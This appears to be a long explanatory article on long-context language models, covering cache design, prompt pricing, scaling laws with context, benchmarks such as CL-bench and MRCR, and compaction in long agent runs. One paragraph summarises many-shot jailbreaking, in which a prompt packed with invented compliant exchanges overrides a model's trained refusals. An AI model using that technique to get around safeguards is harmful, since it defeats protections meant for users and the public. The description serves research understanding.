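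DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token for its long-range entries, a figure that follows from its published design. Only four of its 40 layers create these entries, and the others reuse them. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps one entry per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value and take 256 bytes at half a byte each. Scale factors add 32 bytes and the index key used for searching adds 68, so an entry takes 356 bytes, and 2.5 entries take 890.

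At this rate, a million tokens take up 0.89 GB. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token. Ten billion tokens would take up 8.9 TB, compared with 2.6 petabytes for the illustrative model. Searching such a context therefore now looks like a bigger obstacle than storing it.

An agent reads far more than it writes because every tool call returns new text, so reducing the computation needed for reading is valuable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passes most of this text through only the first half of its layers and derives the long-range entries for the second half from the result. It therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

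An agent also sends the model almost the same history at every step. DeepSeek keeps the long-range entries on disk for at least 72 hours so the model doesn't have to process that history again. It keeps the entries for the 128-token windows only for minutes. If these are missing, the model recomputes them approximately from the last 128 tokens, whereas recomputing them exactly would take 128 tokens for every layer.

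### What the savings cost in quality

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the computing and 7% of the cache. The computing figures are the developer's estimates of the arithmetic required. The developer gave lower-precision operations less weight, so the electricity bill for running the model may not fall by the same proportion.

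DeepSeek's scores on LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long documents, show no obvious penalty. They are for base models:

| Model | Total parameters | KV cache at a million tokens (V3.2 = 100%) | LongBench-V2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 100% | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 7% | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | about 2% | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 10% | 51.5 |

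V4-Flash beat V3.2 with less than half the parameters and a fourteenth of the cache. But it also trained on better data, so other improvements may have hidden some harm from compression. The comparison between the two Flash models is more worrying. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. It gained 12 points on a test of factual knowledge but only half a point here. Its smaller cache could be the reason, though the report doesn't isolate the cache's effect.

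DeepSeek reports very small losses from individual techniques. Storing the indexer's scores at lower precision doubled the speed of selection and preserved 99.7% of the entries the model would otherwise have picked. DeepSeek calls the loss from approximate reconstruction negligible. The company kept the 128-token windows at higher precision because they proved more sensitive.

Such tests may still miss rare failures, because an average over many questions can hide the one case in which the indexer misses the exception for trade fairs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that selection errors and approximate reconstruction could reduce the model's abilities in untested cases. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that retrieval gets noticeably worse beyond 128,000 tokens, although the model accepts a million.

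### From 32,000 tokens to a million

According to *The million token models*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, context windows became a headline feature when GPT-4 passed 32,000 tokens in 2023, and 128,000 was still exceptional in early 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a million tokens in 2025, and by spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus did too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, also has a limit of a million, and OpenAI's published long-context tests of GPT-6 Astra stop at the same length.

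This doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimate that context lengths grow thirtyfold each year:

| Year | Large advertised windows (tokens) | Thirtyfold yearly growth from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2024 | 128,000 | 960,000 |
| 2025 | 1 million | 29 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | 864 million |

Windows grew about thirtyfold over three years, or a little more than threefold a year. Some models exceeded these figures. Meta claims 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which would raise the rate to nearly sevenfold a year. But according to the newsletter, Scout's recall got worse beyond a million tokens in independent tests.

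Epoch AI's rate is more plausible as a description of what laboratories could build early in this period. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens but did not release it because of the cost. That window was ten times the length the thirtyfold trend gives for 2024. So the later plateau probably reflects what developers thought worth selling more than what they could build.

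DeepSeek's two 2026 reports support this reading. The company cut the cache to a quarter of its size between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash but kept the window at a million tokens, so it used the saving to make the same length cheaper. That may be sensible, since most tasks don't come with 10 million tokens of relevant material.

How soon months of work could fit into the context depends on how fast windows grow. Going from a million tokens to 10 billion would take less than three years at thirtyfold annual growth and about eight years at threefold. If windows stay at a million tokens, software would have to select from the record of that work or summarise it.

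### The price of a long prompt

Providers charge for input by the token. On 13 March 2026, Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts, and the newsletter put the price of Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens at any length. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million up to 272,000 tokens and $5 beyond, with the higher price applying to the whole session once a request crossed the limit. The prices from that spring work out as follows:

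| Model | Input price per million tokens | Prompt of 200,000 tokens | Prompt of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $1.00 | $4.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $0.60 | $2.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50, or $5 past 272,000 tokens | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.40 | $1.80 |

All three companies have released newer models since, so these prices are more useful for showing the pattern than for estimating a bill in October 2026. The newsletter is also not a careful source. It credits Anthropic with a retrieval test that *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to OpenAI, and its flat price for Gemini needs checking against Google's price list.

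With full attention, each token of a long prompt takes more computation than a token of a short one, so a flat price per token wouldn't match the cost of processing it. With a design like DeepSeek's, the cost per token barely rises as prompts get longer, so a flat price makes sense. The other companies don't publish their architectures, so their prices may reflect similar savings or a willingness to subsidise long prompts.

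Sending 900,000 tokens once costs a few dollars, but an agent may send a long history many times. Suppose each step adds 10,000 tokens and the agent resends the whole history at every step. After 100 steps the history has a million tokens, but the agent has sent 50.5 million. At $5 per million, that costs about $250, compared with $5 if each token were read only once. Stored caches let a provider avoid most of the repeated computing and charge less for it.

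Long prompts are slow to process as well as expensive. According to the newsletter, prefill at full length can take more than two minutes before the first word appears. An employee might accept that wait for an overnight job, but not each time she corrects a date.

### Can long contexts make a model know less?

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, at Johns Hopkins University, argue that when the training context already contains the relevant information, a model can predict the next token by looking it up, so training does less to store that information in its weights. They call this the Information Abundance Paradox. A model that has learned to look information up in this way should do well when it is given the right text and badly when the text is missing or wrong. Their argument challenges developers' general assumption that training on longer contexts can only help, provided it's affordable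 and the documents are good.

The researchers first compared released models from two families. Phi-3 has versions with windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and OLMo 3 has versions with 8,000 and 65,000. The long versions scored lower on ordinary short tests even though they had trained on more data. But the versions differ in several ways other than window length, so the researchers trained their own models.

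For their main experiment, they trained models with 20 million, 55 million, 259 million and 750 million parameters, each on 10 billion tokens from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books. They used only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window gave the model more of one coherent text instead of unrelated documents placed end to end. They varied the window length and kept the data, the number of tokens and the training settings the same.

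The finished models were tested without examples or supporting documents. Accuracy on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions rose with the training window up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Loss on a set of language-modelling tests was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes, so within this range, a bigger model didn't remove the decline.

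The long-window model may instead have done worse because most of the test questions are short and it had much less practice with short inputs. A model trained with a window of 2,048 tokens makes every training prediction from fewer than 2,048 earlier tokens, while one trained with a window of 65,536 makes only 3% of its predictions from so few. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that the best window depends partly on the length of the test items. The pretraining experiment therefore shows that a longer window can be worse but doesn't establish that the model moved its knowledge from weights to context.

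Their second experiment separates the two explanations better because it keeps the number of documents fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the question's field. The researchers then tested the models on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents.

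The more relevant the training documents were, the better the models did with supporting documents, the worse they did without any, and the more often wrong documents misled them. These effects appeared across model sizes and fields. If a company fine-tunes an expense assistant with the correct policy always in its context, the assistant may become very good at applying whatever policy it receives, even an outdated one.

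Training with relevant documents shifted the weight changes toward attention and away from the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately and that earlier research links to stored facts. To test whether this shift mattered, the researchers trained only one of the two parts at a time. Training only the feed-forward networks gave better results without documents, while training only attention gave better results with supporting documents and made the models easier to mislead.

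The shift happens only on some tasks. In tiny models trained on artificial rules, reliance on the context grew with the number of examples when the task was an operation on bits or strings. It stayed flat for arithmetic modulo 10 and changed only at the longest length for a simple cipher. The researchers conclude that models come to depend on the context when it offers an easier solution than learning the rule.

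### What the mathematics proves

The paper also has a theoretical argument. Let τ stand for the task, meaning the particular source that produces the data, and let W stand for the trained weights. I(W; τ) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the task. The researchers then ask how little of this information a model could have and still keep its average error at or below some level ρ, when it can read k tokens:

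I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) for which the error is at most ρ

If m is larger than k, then I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ), so a longer context never raises the minimum a model must store. This is because a model that can read m tokens can ignore the extra ones and do exactly what the model with k tokens does.

If every claim in the training data comes with the hotel cap, for example, a model can fill in the forms without storing the cap in its weights. But the theorem covers only the minimum that a model needs to store. It doesn't guarantee that training reaches that minimum, and a model could both store the cap and read it from the context. The theorem also doesn't predict a best window length, since the minimum can only stay the same or fall as the context grows. Evidence that real models store less has to come from the experiments.

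### How far the result carries

The largest model in the pretraining experiment had 750 million parameters, and all the training text came from one collection of long books. The amount of data may matter even more. The experiment used 10 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 4,500 times as many. Qiu cites a separate argument that the amount of training data limits the best context length. If so, the best window in the experiment would be much shorter than the one a commercial developer would find.

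The experiment also gave every run the same number of tokens, not the same amount of computing. Attention takes more computing per token in a longer window, so the long-window models received more computing and still did worse. Equalizing the computing would mean giving them fewer tokens, which would probably increase their disadvantage. The mismatch makes the exact peaks uncertain, but it doesn't explain the decline.

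Developers also train models differently from the experiment. Uzunoglu and colleagues used one window length throughout training, while DeepSeek trained on shorter sequences first, when its models may have acquired much of their knowledge. After 11 trillion tokens of training at the million-token length, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base answered 42.3% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, compared with 30.1% for V4-Flash-Base. This rules out a collapse of factual knowledge, but V4.1-Flash also had more parameters, more data and a separate set of lookup tables with 196 billion parameters, which could hide a smaller loss. Measuring any loss from the long stage would require training the same model again without it.

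## What a model gains from more context, and where it fails to use it

In-context learning lets a model learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose the expense assistant's prompt includes four lines from old claims: taxi 4410, train 4410, hotel 4420, lunch 4430. If the employee adds a tram ticket, a current model will probably give it code 4410, even though these codes are specific to her company. Given another company's claims, it would use that company's code.

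Attention makes this possible. In a simplified picture, an early layer marks each code with the item before it. In a later layer, the query at the tram ticket matches the codes marked "taxi" and "train" better than the one marked "hotel", so the output contains mostly information about 4410.

The prompt could also contain a manual that says "taxis and all public transport take code 4410". The model then has to find the rule, understand it and apply it, sometimes contrary to what it would do by default, rather than infer the rule from examples. A manual can also cover cases that no example shows, such as a hired bicycle.

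In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and popularised prompting with a handful of examples. By 2024, context windows could hold hundreds of examples. That year, Cem Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant obeys harmful requests. This makes the model more likely to obey the next harmful request. Enough examples can evidently override behaviour that a developer trained into the weights.

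### A scaling law that includes context

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 have no term for the prompt. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added one and predicted task scores instead of loss:

P = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × σ(w − n)

P is the score, from 0 to 1. C is the compute used to train the model, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and w is the context window. The first bracket rises from 0 toward 1 as training compute grows, and the second does the same as the prompt grows. The last term, σ, is close to 1 while the prompt fits in the window and drops to nearly 0 when it doesn't. (The paper prints the difference as n − w, which would penalise short prompts under the usual definition of σ.) The other six letters are constants fitted separately for each task.

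The experiments used Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023 with windows of 4,000 tokens. Five more versions of each model, with windows of up to 128,000 tokens, were made by rescaling token positions and training the model a little more. The 12 versions answered 6,550 questions in arithmetic, common sense and translation into English, with up to 511 solved examples in the prompt. In one of the arithmetic sets, 511 examples take up about 91,000 tokens.

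The average prediction error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. Without the window term, the average error on arithmetic prompts that were longer than the window was 0.104 instead of 0.014. The researchers also report that the curves extrapolate well to prompts longer than those used for fitting.

For arithmetic, the fitted constants in the first bracket are A = 9.96, C₀ = 9.7 × 10^29 and α = 0.26. Training Llama-2-7B took 7.77 × 10^22 operations, so:

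A(C/C₀)^α = 9.96 × (8.0 × 10^−8)^0.26 = 0.142

1 − exp(−0.142) = 0.133

The second bracket can't exceed 1, so the formula limits Llama-2-7B to about 13% on these questions, however many examples the prompt contains. The exponent β determines how quickly a model approaches its limit. If a prompt already brings the model to half its limit, doubling the length of the prompt multiplies the quantity inside the second exponential by 2^β. The three tasks come out like this:

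| Task | Limit for Llama-2-7B | Limit for Llama-2-13B | Share of the limit after doubling a prompt that gave half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (β = 0.56) | 13% | 16% | 64% |
| Common sense (β = 1.12) | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| Translation (β = 2.97) | 14% | 16% | over 99% |

Translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, so a score of 14% doesn't mean 86% of the sentences were wrong. The models could already translate and needed only a few examples to identify the task. In arithmetic, additional examples kept helping for longer, though each doubling helped less than the last.

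Because the formula multiplies its terms, more context can't make up for a weak model. The prompt only determines how much of the model's limit it reaches. Raising the arithmetic limit from 13% to 50% would take about 440 times the training compute of Llama-2-7B, an extrapolation far beyond any model in the study. Richer prompts also help a stronger model more, because the same share of a higher limit is a larger gain.

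Montgomery and colleagues chose the product because they expected computing and context to complement each other, so its good fit is encouraging but doesn't prove the form is right. The evidence on computing is especially thin because the models used for fitting differ by only a factor of two in the computing used to train them. The five other models used as a test span a factor of about 83, less than the three orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract.

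Many of the test errors are near or below 5 percentage points, but that is less impressive when the scores are low. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the formula can predict at most 10% on arithmetic, and the model scored 6.6 points above the prediction. On common sense it scored 26 points above. Gemma-2-2B was trained with less compute than Llama-2-7B but came out a year later, so its advantage may come from better data and methods, which the formula doesn't account for.

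The constants C₀ and n₀ also can't be interpreted on their own, because only the ratio A/C₀^α affects the first bracket and only B/n₀^β affects the second. Qiu describes n₀ as a characteristic context length for each task, but the fitted value for arithmetic, 1.3 × 10^5, is at the upper edge of the range that the fitting software could search. A different range might have given a different n₀ and an equally good curve.

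The limits apply to prompts full of solved examples, which show a model how to do something. A prompt that supplies a missing fact, such as the hotel cap, may help a small model much more, because using the fact takes little skill. That is why developers compare retrieval with larger models.

### Learning something new from a prompt

Arithmetic examples mostly help a model use what it learned in training. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn unfamiliar material from context. Experts wrote its 500 contexts, which contain knowledge that was invented, altered or too obscure for a model to have learned. One context describes the complete legal system of a fictional country. Others contain a description of a new programming language, the manual for an unfamiliar product, or measurements from which the model has to work out a physical law. The experts spent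 about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

The benchmark has 1,899 tasks. Each comes with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and a model has to meet all of them to solve the task. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. When the researchers removed the context, the solving rate fell below 1%, so nearly all the successes came from learning in the prompt. By Qiu's measure of a context's value, with the bare task as the baseline, the contexts were worth about 0.23 per task. These are the results for five of the ten models, as percentages of tasks solved:

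| Model | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Inferring laws and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Under this strict scoring, a model can get most of the details right and still solve few tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would solve only 17% of tasks, which is about the average for the ten models. Strict scoring is still reasonable for work like an expense claim, where one wrong field can get the whole claim rejected. The scores date from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

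Applying a stated rule was easier than discovering one. Among the rule-system tasks, GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of those on laws and regulations, where the model has to find a provision and apply it. Most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's overall rate slightly, from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. With more effort, GPT-5.2 gained little or got worse in several subcategories.

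Dou and colleagues classified the errors, and one answer could contain several kinds. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misused it in 62%. Models that solved more tasks generally ignored less, but every model misused material in at least 60% of its failures. This suggests that models have improved faster at noticing the right passage than at understanding what to do with it. At least a third of each model's failures also included a format error, meaning that the model broke an explicit instruction about the form of its answer.

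In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a software command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the documentation contained no such command. It then wrote an alternative procedure that left out the legally required request for airspace, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. The procedure also didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it. The answer met two of four requirements.

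A model can also apply what it learned in training instead of the rules in its context. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, a player may not drop a pawn into a column that already contains one of their own unpromoted pawns. *MMCL-Bench* (2026), which tests learning from images and video as well as text, changes the rule so that two pawns in a column are legal and three are not. Claude Opus 4.6 judged a legal drop illegal because it applied the usual rule. Similarly, if most companies reimburse breakfast, an expense assistant could approve it at a company that doesn't.

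But models don't always fall back on prior knowledge. In another *MMCL-Bench* case, GPT-5.4 inferred from pictures of a normal and an abnormal factory process that the machine was supposed to sort pieces by colour, and it identified a red piece entering the blue area. Both are single illustrative cases, so they show that each outcome is possible but not how common it is.

### Finding, telling apart and combining

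Long-context tests usually require less learning and use much longer prompts. In the simplest test, the model must find one fact, called the needle, hidden in unrelated text. In the expense example, this would be like finding the hotel cap in a policy that contains only one price. The wording of the question often strongly hints at where to look.

OpenAI's MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution) is harder. A long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the fifth. The model therefore has to keep track of the poems' order as well as find them. If it found all eight and picked one at random, it would be right 12.5% of the time. The expense assistant would need this ability if the employee had corrected her hotel bill seven times and asked for the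 third version.

Other tests require a model to combine evidence. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of connections between points and must find, for example, which points can be reached from a starting point in a certain number of steps. Each connection is easy to read, but missing one can make the answer wrong. Anthropic uses both MRCR v2 and GraphWalks in the long-context part of a system card, its published report on a model's tests and risks.

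MRCR v2 has the most published scores at long lengths:

| Model | Score on shorter prompts | Score near a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 76% or 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |

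The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports the score for Sonnet 4.5 and the lower figure for Opus 4.6. The Gemini scores come from R&D World. The website AllThings.How gives the higher figure for Opus 4.6 and both scores for Opus 4.7, which it takes from Anthropic's system card. OpenAI published the GPT results in September 2026. Developers measured nearly all of these scores on their own models.

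The rows aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI averages over a range of lengths and takes the best score across levels of reasoning effort. R&D World also warns that the test versions differ, because Google moved to a harder one with eight needles. Comparisons within a row, or between two models from one developer, are safer.

Such comparisons show that a context window can be much less useful than its advertised size suggests. Gemini 3 Pro accepted a million tokens in late 2025, but its score fell by about two-thirds between 128,000 and a million. The comparisons also show fast improvement. At the longest lengths, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 26 points short of a perfect score and GPT-6 Astra only 4. If independent testers confirm the result, the best model can tell eight similar passages apart nearly perfectly at a million tokens.

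Progress hasn't been steady, however. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, though their context windows are the same size. Meanwhile, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. A model that is better overall can still be worse at using a long prompt, so a company should repeat its own long-document tests before upgrading its expense assistant.

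Evidence on how well models combine scattered information is weaker. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists no GraphWalks score. CodingFleet, a blog that collects benchmark results, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96% at finding a single needle in a million tokens, 74% on MRCR v2, and 45% on the GraphWalks task of tracing a path outward. This order of difficulty is plausible, but the blog attributes Gemini 3 Pro's MRCR score to a different Gemini model, so its figures need checking. Summarising also requires evidence from a whole document, and *The million token models* reports that most models got worse at it beyond 32,000 tokens on HELMET, a benchmark from Princeton researchers.

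### Why a longer prompt is harder

The attention formula shows one reason. Suppose the hotel cap scores s for the current query and the other n − 1 tokens all score 0. The weight on the cap is then:

weight = exp(s) / (exp(s) + n − 1)

With s = 10, the cap gets almost all the weight in a short prompt and very little in a long one. Now suppose the prompt also contains seven outdated caps that match the query equally well:

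| Tokens in the prompt | Weight on the right cap, no rivals | Weight on the right cap, seven equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 8% |
| 1 million | 2% | 2% |

The first column shows the effect of length alone. The extra text doesn't resemble the cap, so each token of it gets very little weight, but there are so many tokens that these weights add up. To keep half the weight, the cap's score has to rise from 6.9 at a thousand tokens to 13.8 at a million. The second column shows the effect of distracting passages, which can cause most of their harm in a short prompt.

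The table covers only one attention head, and a real model combines many heads over many layers, so it doesn't predict accuracy. But it suggests that the two problems need different remedies. Some methods of extending a context window, including the one Montgomery and colleagues used, rescale the attention scores to counteract the effect of length. Sparse attention drops most of the irrelevant tokens before computing any weights. Neither helps with last year's hotel cap, which looks as relevant as this year's. To avoid using the old cap, the model has to compare dates, or the software has to keep the old policy out of the prompt.

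Position may matter too. *The million token models* claims that models give less weight to text in the middle of the window than at the beginning or end, but it cites no experiment. A single MRCR score for each length can't test this, because it averages over the needles' positions. A controlled test would move one clause from page 1 to page 250 to page 500 of the same policy and change nothing else, so that any change in accuracy would be due to position.

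In *CL-bench*, Dou and colleagues also found that all five models in their main comparison solved a smaller share of tasks when inputs were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell by more than 20 points from the shortest group to the longest. But the longer inputs contained different material and probably more rules to follow, so some of the decline may reflect harder tasks. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers would have to add irrelevant text to the short tasks and run them again.

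A model can also find the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. Having the assistant quote the relevant clause before it fills in the form can show where the error occurred. If it quotes the right cap but enters the wrong amount, the failure was in its reasoning rather than its search. The drone case looks like this kind of failure, because Gemini 3 Pro had evidently read at least part of the safety material it failed to apply.

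### Trained at one length, used at another

Amodei's tentative explanation, quoted by the Dwarkesh Podcast, was that models serve longer contexts than they trained on. Montgomery and colleagues provide a good test of it, because they tried every version of their Llama models at every prompt length. They used RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks based on hidden needles. These are the scores for some of the Llama-2-7B versions:

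| Longest training length | 4,000-token prompts | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (original) | 82.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32,000 | 74.6% | 51.7% | 31.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 64,000 | 79.4% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 128,000 | 77.6% | 55.2% | 43.9% | 38.3% | 12.9% |

Every version in the table scored zero beyond its training length, which strongly supports Amodei's claim. Training to a length greater than the prompt's also helped. On prompts of 32,000 tokens, the version trained to that length scored 31.7%, and the version trained to twice that length scored 53.0%.

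But training length doesn't explain all of the decline. The version trained to 128,000 tokens lost almost half its score between 4,000 and 32,000, although 32,000 is only a quarter of its training length. A supporter of Amodei's explanation could reply that this version had barely trained on long text. The extension used 25,600 long sequences (400 steps of 64 each), which made up less than 0.2% of all its training tokens. On this view, a model's performance at a given length depends on how much it trained at that length, not only on whether it did.

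The comparison between DeepSeek's two Flash models is inconclusive because V4.1-Flash had both a long training stage at a million tokens and a smaller cache. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is equally hard to interpret without knowing the context lengths Anthropic used to train each model. Anthropic could have trained the later model on less long-context data, which would fit Amodei's account, or changed something unrelated.

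*CL-bench* is better evidence that training length doesn't explain failures to use context in general. Its inputs average 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window, yet the best model failed to solve three-quarters of the tasks. A model may lose track at 800,000 tokens because it was trained on shorter inputs, but that probably isn't why it would misapply a rule that appeared three pages earlier.

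### Locating the failure

Qiu's four failures are useful here because they call for different repairs. Three of them, availability, fidelity and selection, mostly depend on the software that prepares the context. Utilisation depends mostly on the model. Most of the results above fall into the last group, because the testers put everything the model needed into the prompt:

| Failure | Example from the tests | Likely repair |
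|---|---|---|
| Availability | *CL-bench* solving rates fall below 1% without the context | Give the system access to the information |
| Fidelity | A model may miss details of a demonstration in a video | Supply clearer or less compressed material |
| Selection | Seven outdated caps compete with the current one | Leave the old policies out |
| Utilisation | Claude Opus 4.6 applies the usual shogi rule instead of the new one | Use a better model, or state the exception more prominently |

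The categories in the table are not always distinct. *MMCL-Bench* describes a model that understood the main idea of an instructional video but missed a finer comparison between its stages. Converting the video into tokens may have lost the detail, which would be a fidelity failure, or the model may have received the detail and failed to use it. Selection and utilisation also overlap because, as Qiu notes, the choice and order of passages affect how well a model uses them.

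Qiu predicts that access to current and private information will keep its value as models get stronger, which is true almost by definition. Qiu also predicts that careful selection and formatting will become less valuable, and GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score fits this. If a model can tell eight similar passages apart in a million tokens, an engineer has less reason to filter them beforehand.

To find the value of one item, Qiu proposes removing or replacing it and measuring how much the result changes:

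ΔU_i = E[U | c] − E[U | c without i]

Here i is the item, such as one policy page, c is the full context, and U is again how well the task went. The value can be negative. If acceptance rises from 85 claims in 100 to 88 when the software removes last year's policy, that document had a value of -0.03 per claim. Removing items one at a time can mislead, because items can depend on each other. For example, a page of exceptions is useless without the rule it modifies.

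The company could examine the 15 rejected claims in the same way. It would first check that the assistant had access to every receipt and that the amounts were converted to text correctly, then that the prompt included the relevant clause. It could rerun each claim that passes these checks with only the receipt, the clause and the form in the prompt. If the claim now succeeds, the rest of the prompt caused the failure, and selecting the context better or using a model that handles long contexts better should help. If it still fails, the assistant can't apply the clause even without the other material, and neither a longer window nor a shorter prompt will fix that.

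## Runs that outlast the window: compaction, memory and learning during a task

A long job can produce far more text than a context window holds. When it does, the harness (the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and carries out its actions) has to select which text goes into the window at each step.

Suppose the employee's company wants its finance system to accept claims in foreign currencies, and it gives the job to a coding agent with a window of 200,000 tokens. The agent works for 12 hours and takes 1,200 steps, each adding an average of 5,000 tokens of code, test output and reasoning. That comes to 6 million tokens, or 30 times what the window holds.

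### One job, step by step

The harness starts by giving the model the request, some notes about the project and a list of tools, but not the whole codebase. The agent searches for words such as "currency" and "amount" and opens the files that match. If the code that rounds totals uses the word "value" instead, the agent may never open it. Qiu calls this a selection failure.

The context window fills up after about 40 steps. The fix that takes the least compute is to delete old tool results, as MiroThinker's software does. If the agent needs a deleted result again, it can usually reopen a file, but it can't rerun a test on code it has since changed.

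The harness can also use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary of, say, 20,000 tokens. The summary may record that currency conversion works but leave out that the agent tried a rounding method and dropped it because it broke the tax report. The agent may then try the same method again. Qiu would count this as a failure of fidelity.

Such losses can add up, because the harness has to summarise its own summaries. Going from 200,000 tokens down to 20,000 each time, it would compact this job 33 times. With a window of a million tokens, it would do so only 6 times. If each compaction has the same independent chance of dropping a detail from the start of the job, the detail survives this often:

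| Chance of surviving one compaction | After 6 compactions (1 million tokens) | After 33 compactions (200,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 3% |
| 98% | 89% | 51% |
| 99.5% | 97% | 85% |

Real summaries probably do better than this, since a model tends to copy forward whatever an earlier summary stressed.

The agent can protect important details by writing them to files. It might record a plan, a list of failing tests and the reason it rejected the rounding method. Compaction leaves the files unchanged, but the agent has to reread them, and they can go out of date. A note that gives the wrong source for exchange rates may do more harm than a forgotten one, because the agent will keep relying on it.

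Finally, the agent can hand work to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own windows. One might read 150,000 tokens of code to find every place that assumes amounts are in euros, then return a 1,000-token list. This saves space in the main agent's window, but the main agent can't see what the sub-agent overlooked. Sub-agents working in parallel can also make incompatible choices, such as storing amounts in cents in one file and in whole euros in another.

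A longer window can still help an agent that has all these aids. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of day-long tasks, ByteDance's research group Seed ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens, keeping the harness and working files the same. With the longer window, the model scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

This is good evidence that summaries and files don't fully replace context. But the gap shrank slightly as the run went on, when it should have grown if repeated compaction were the main cause. Seeing more of the material at once may have helped from the beginning.

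### Training a model to manage its own context

A harness usually instructs the model to write summaries. Reinforcement learning can improve them, because writing a summary is an action that training can adjust like any other. If a summary leaves out the failed rounding method and the job fails as a result, training makes that kind of summary less likely. The training signal is weak in a job like the one above, which gets a single score at the end for 33 summaries and 1,200 steps.

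*Reasoning Cache* (2026) applies the idea to mathematical reasoning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward only if it finishes within a training budget of H_train tokens. If it later gets a larger budget, H_test, it has to continue from longer stretches of reasoning than it saw in training. Raising H_train to match would take much more memory and computing and make reinforcement learning less effective, and the next problem may need a still larger budget.

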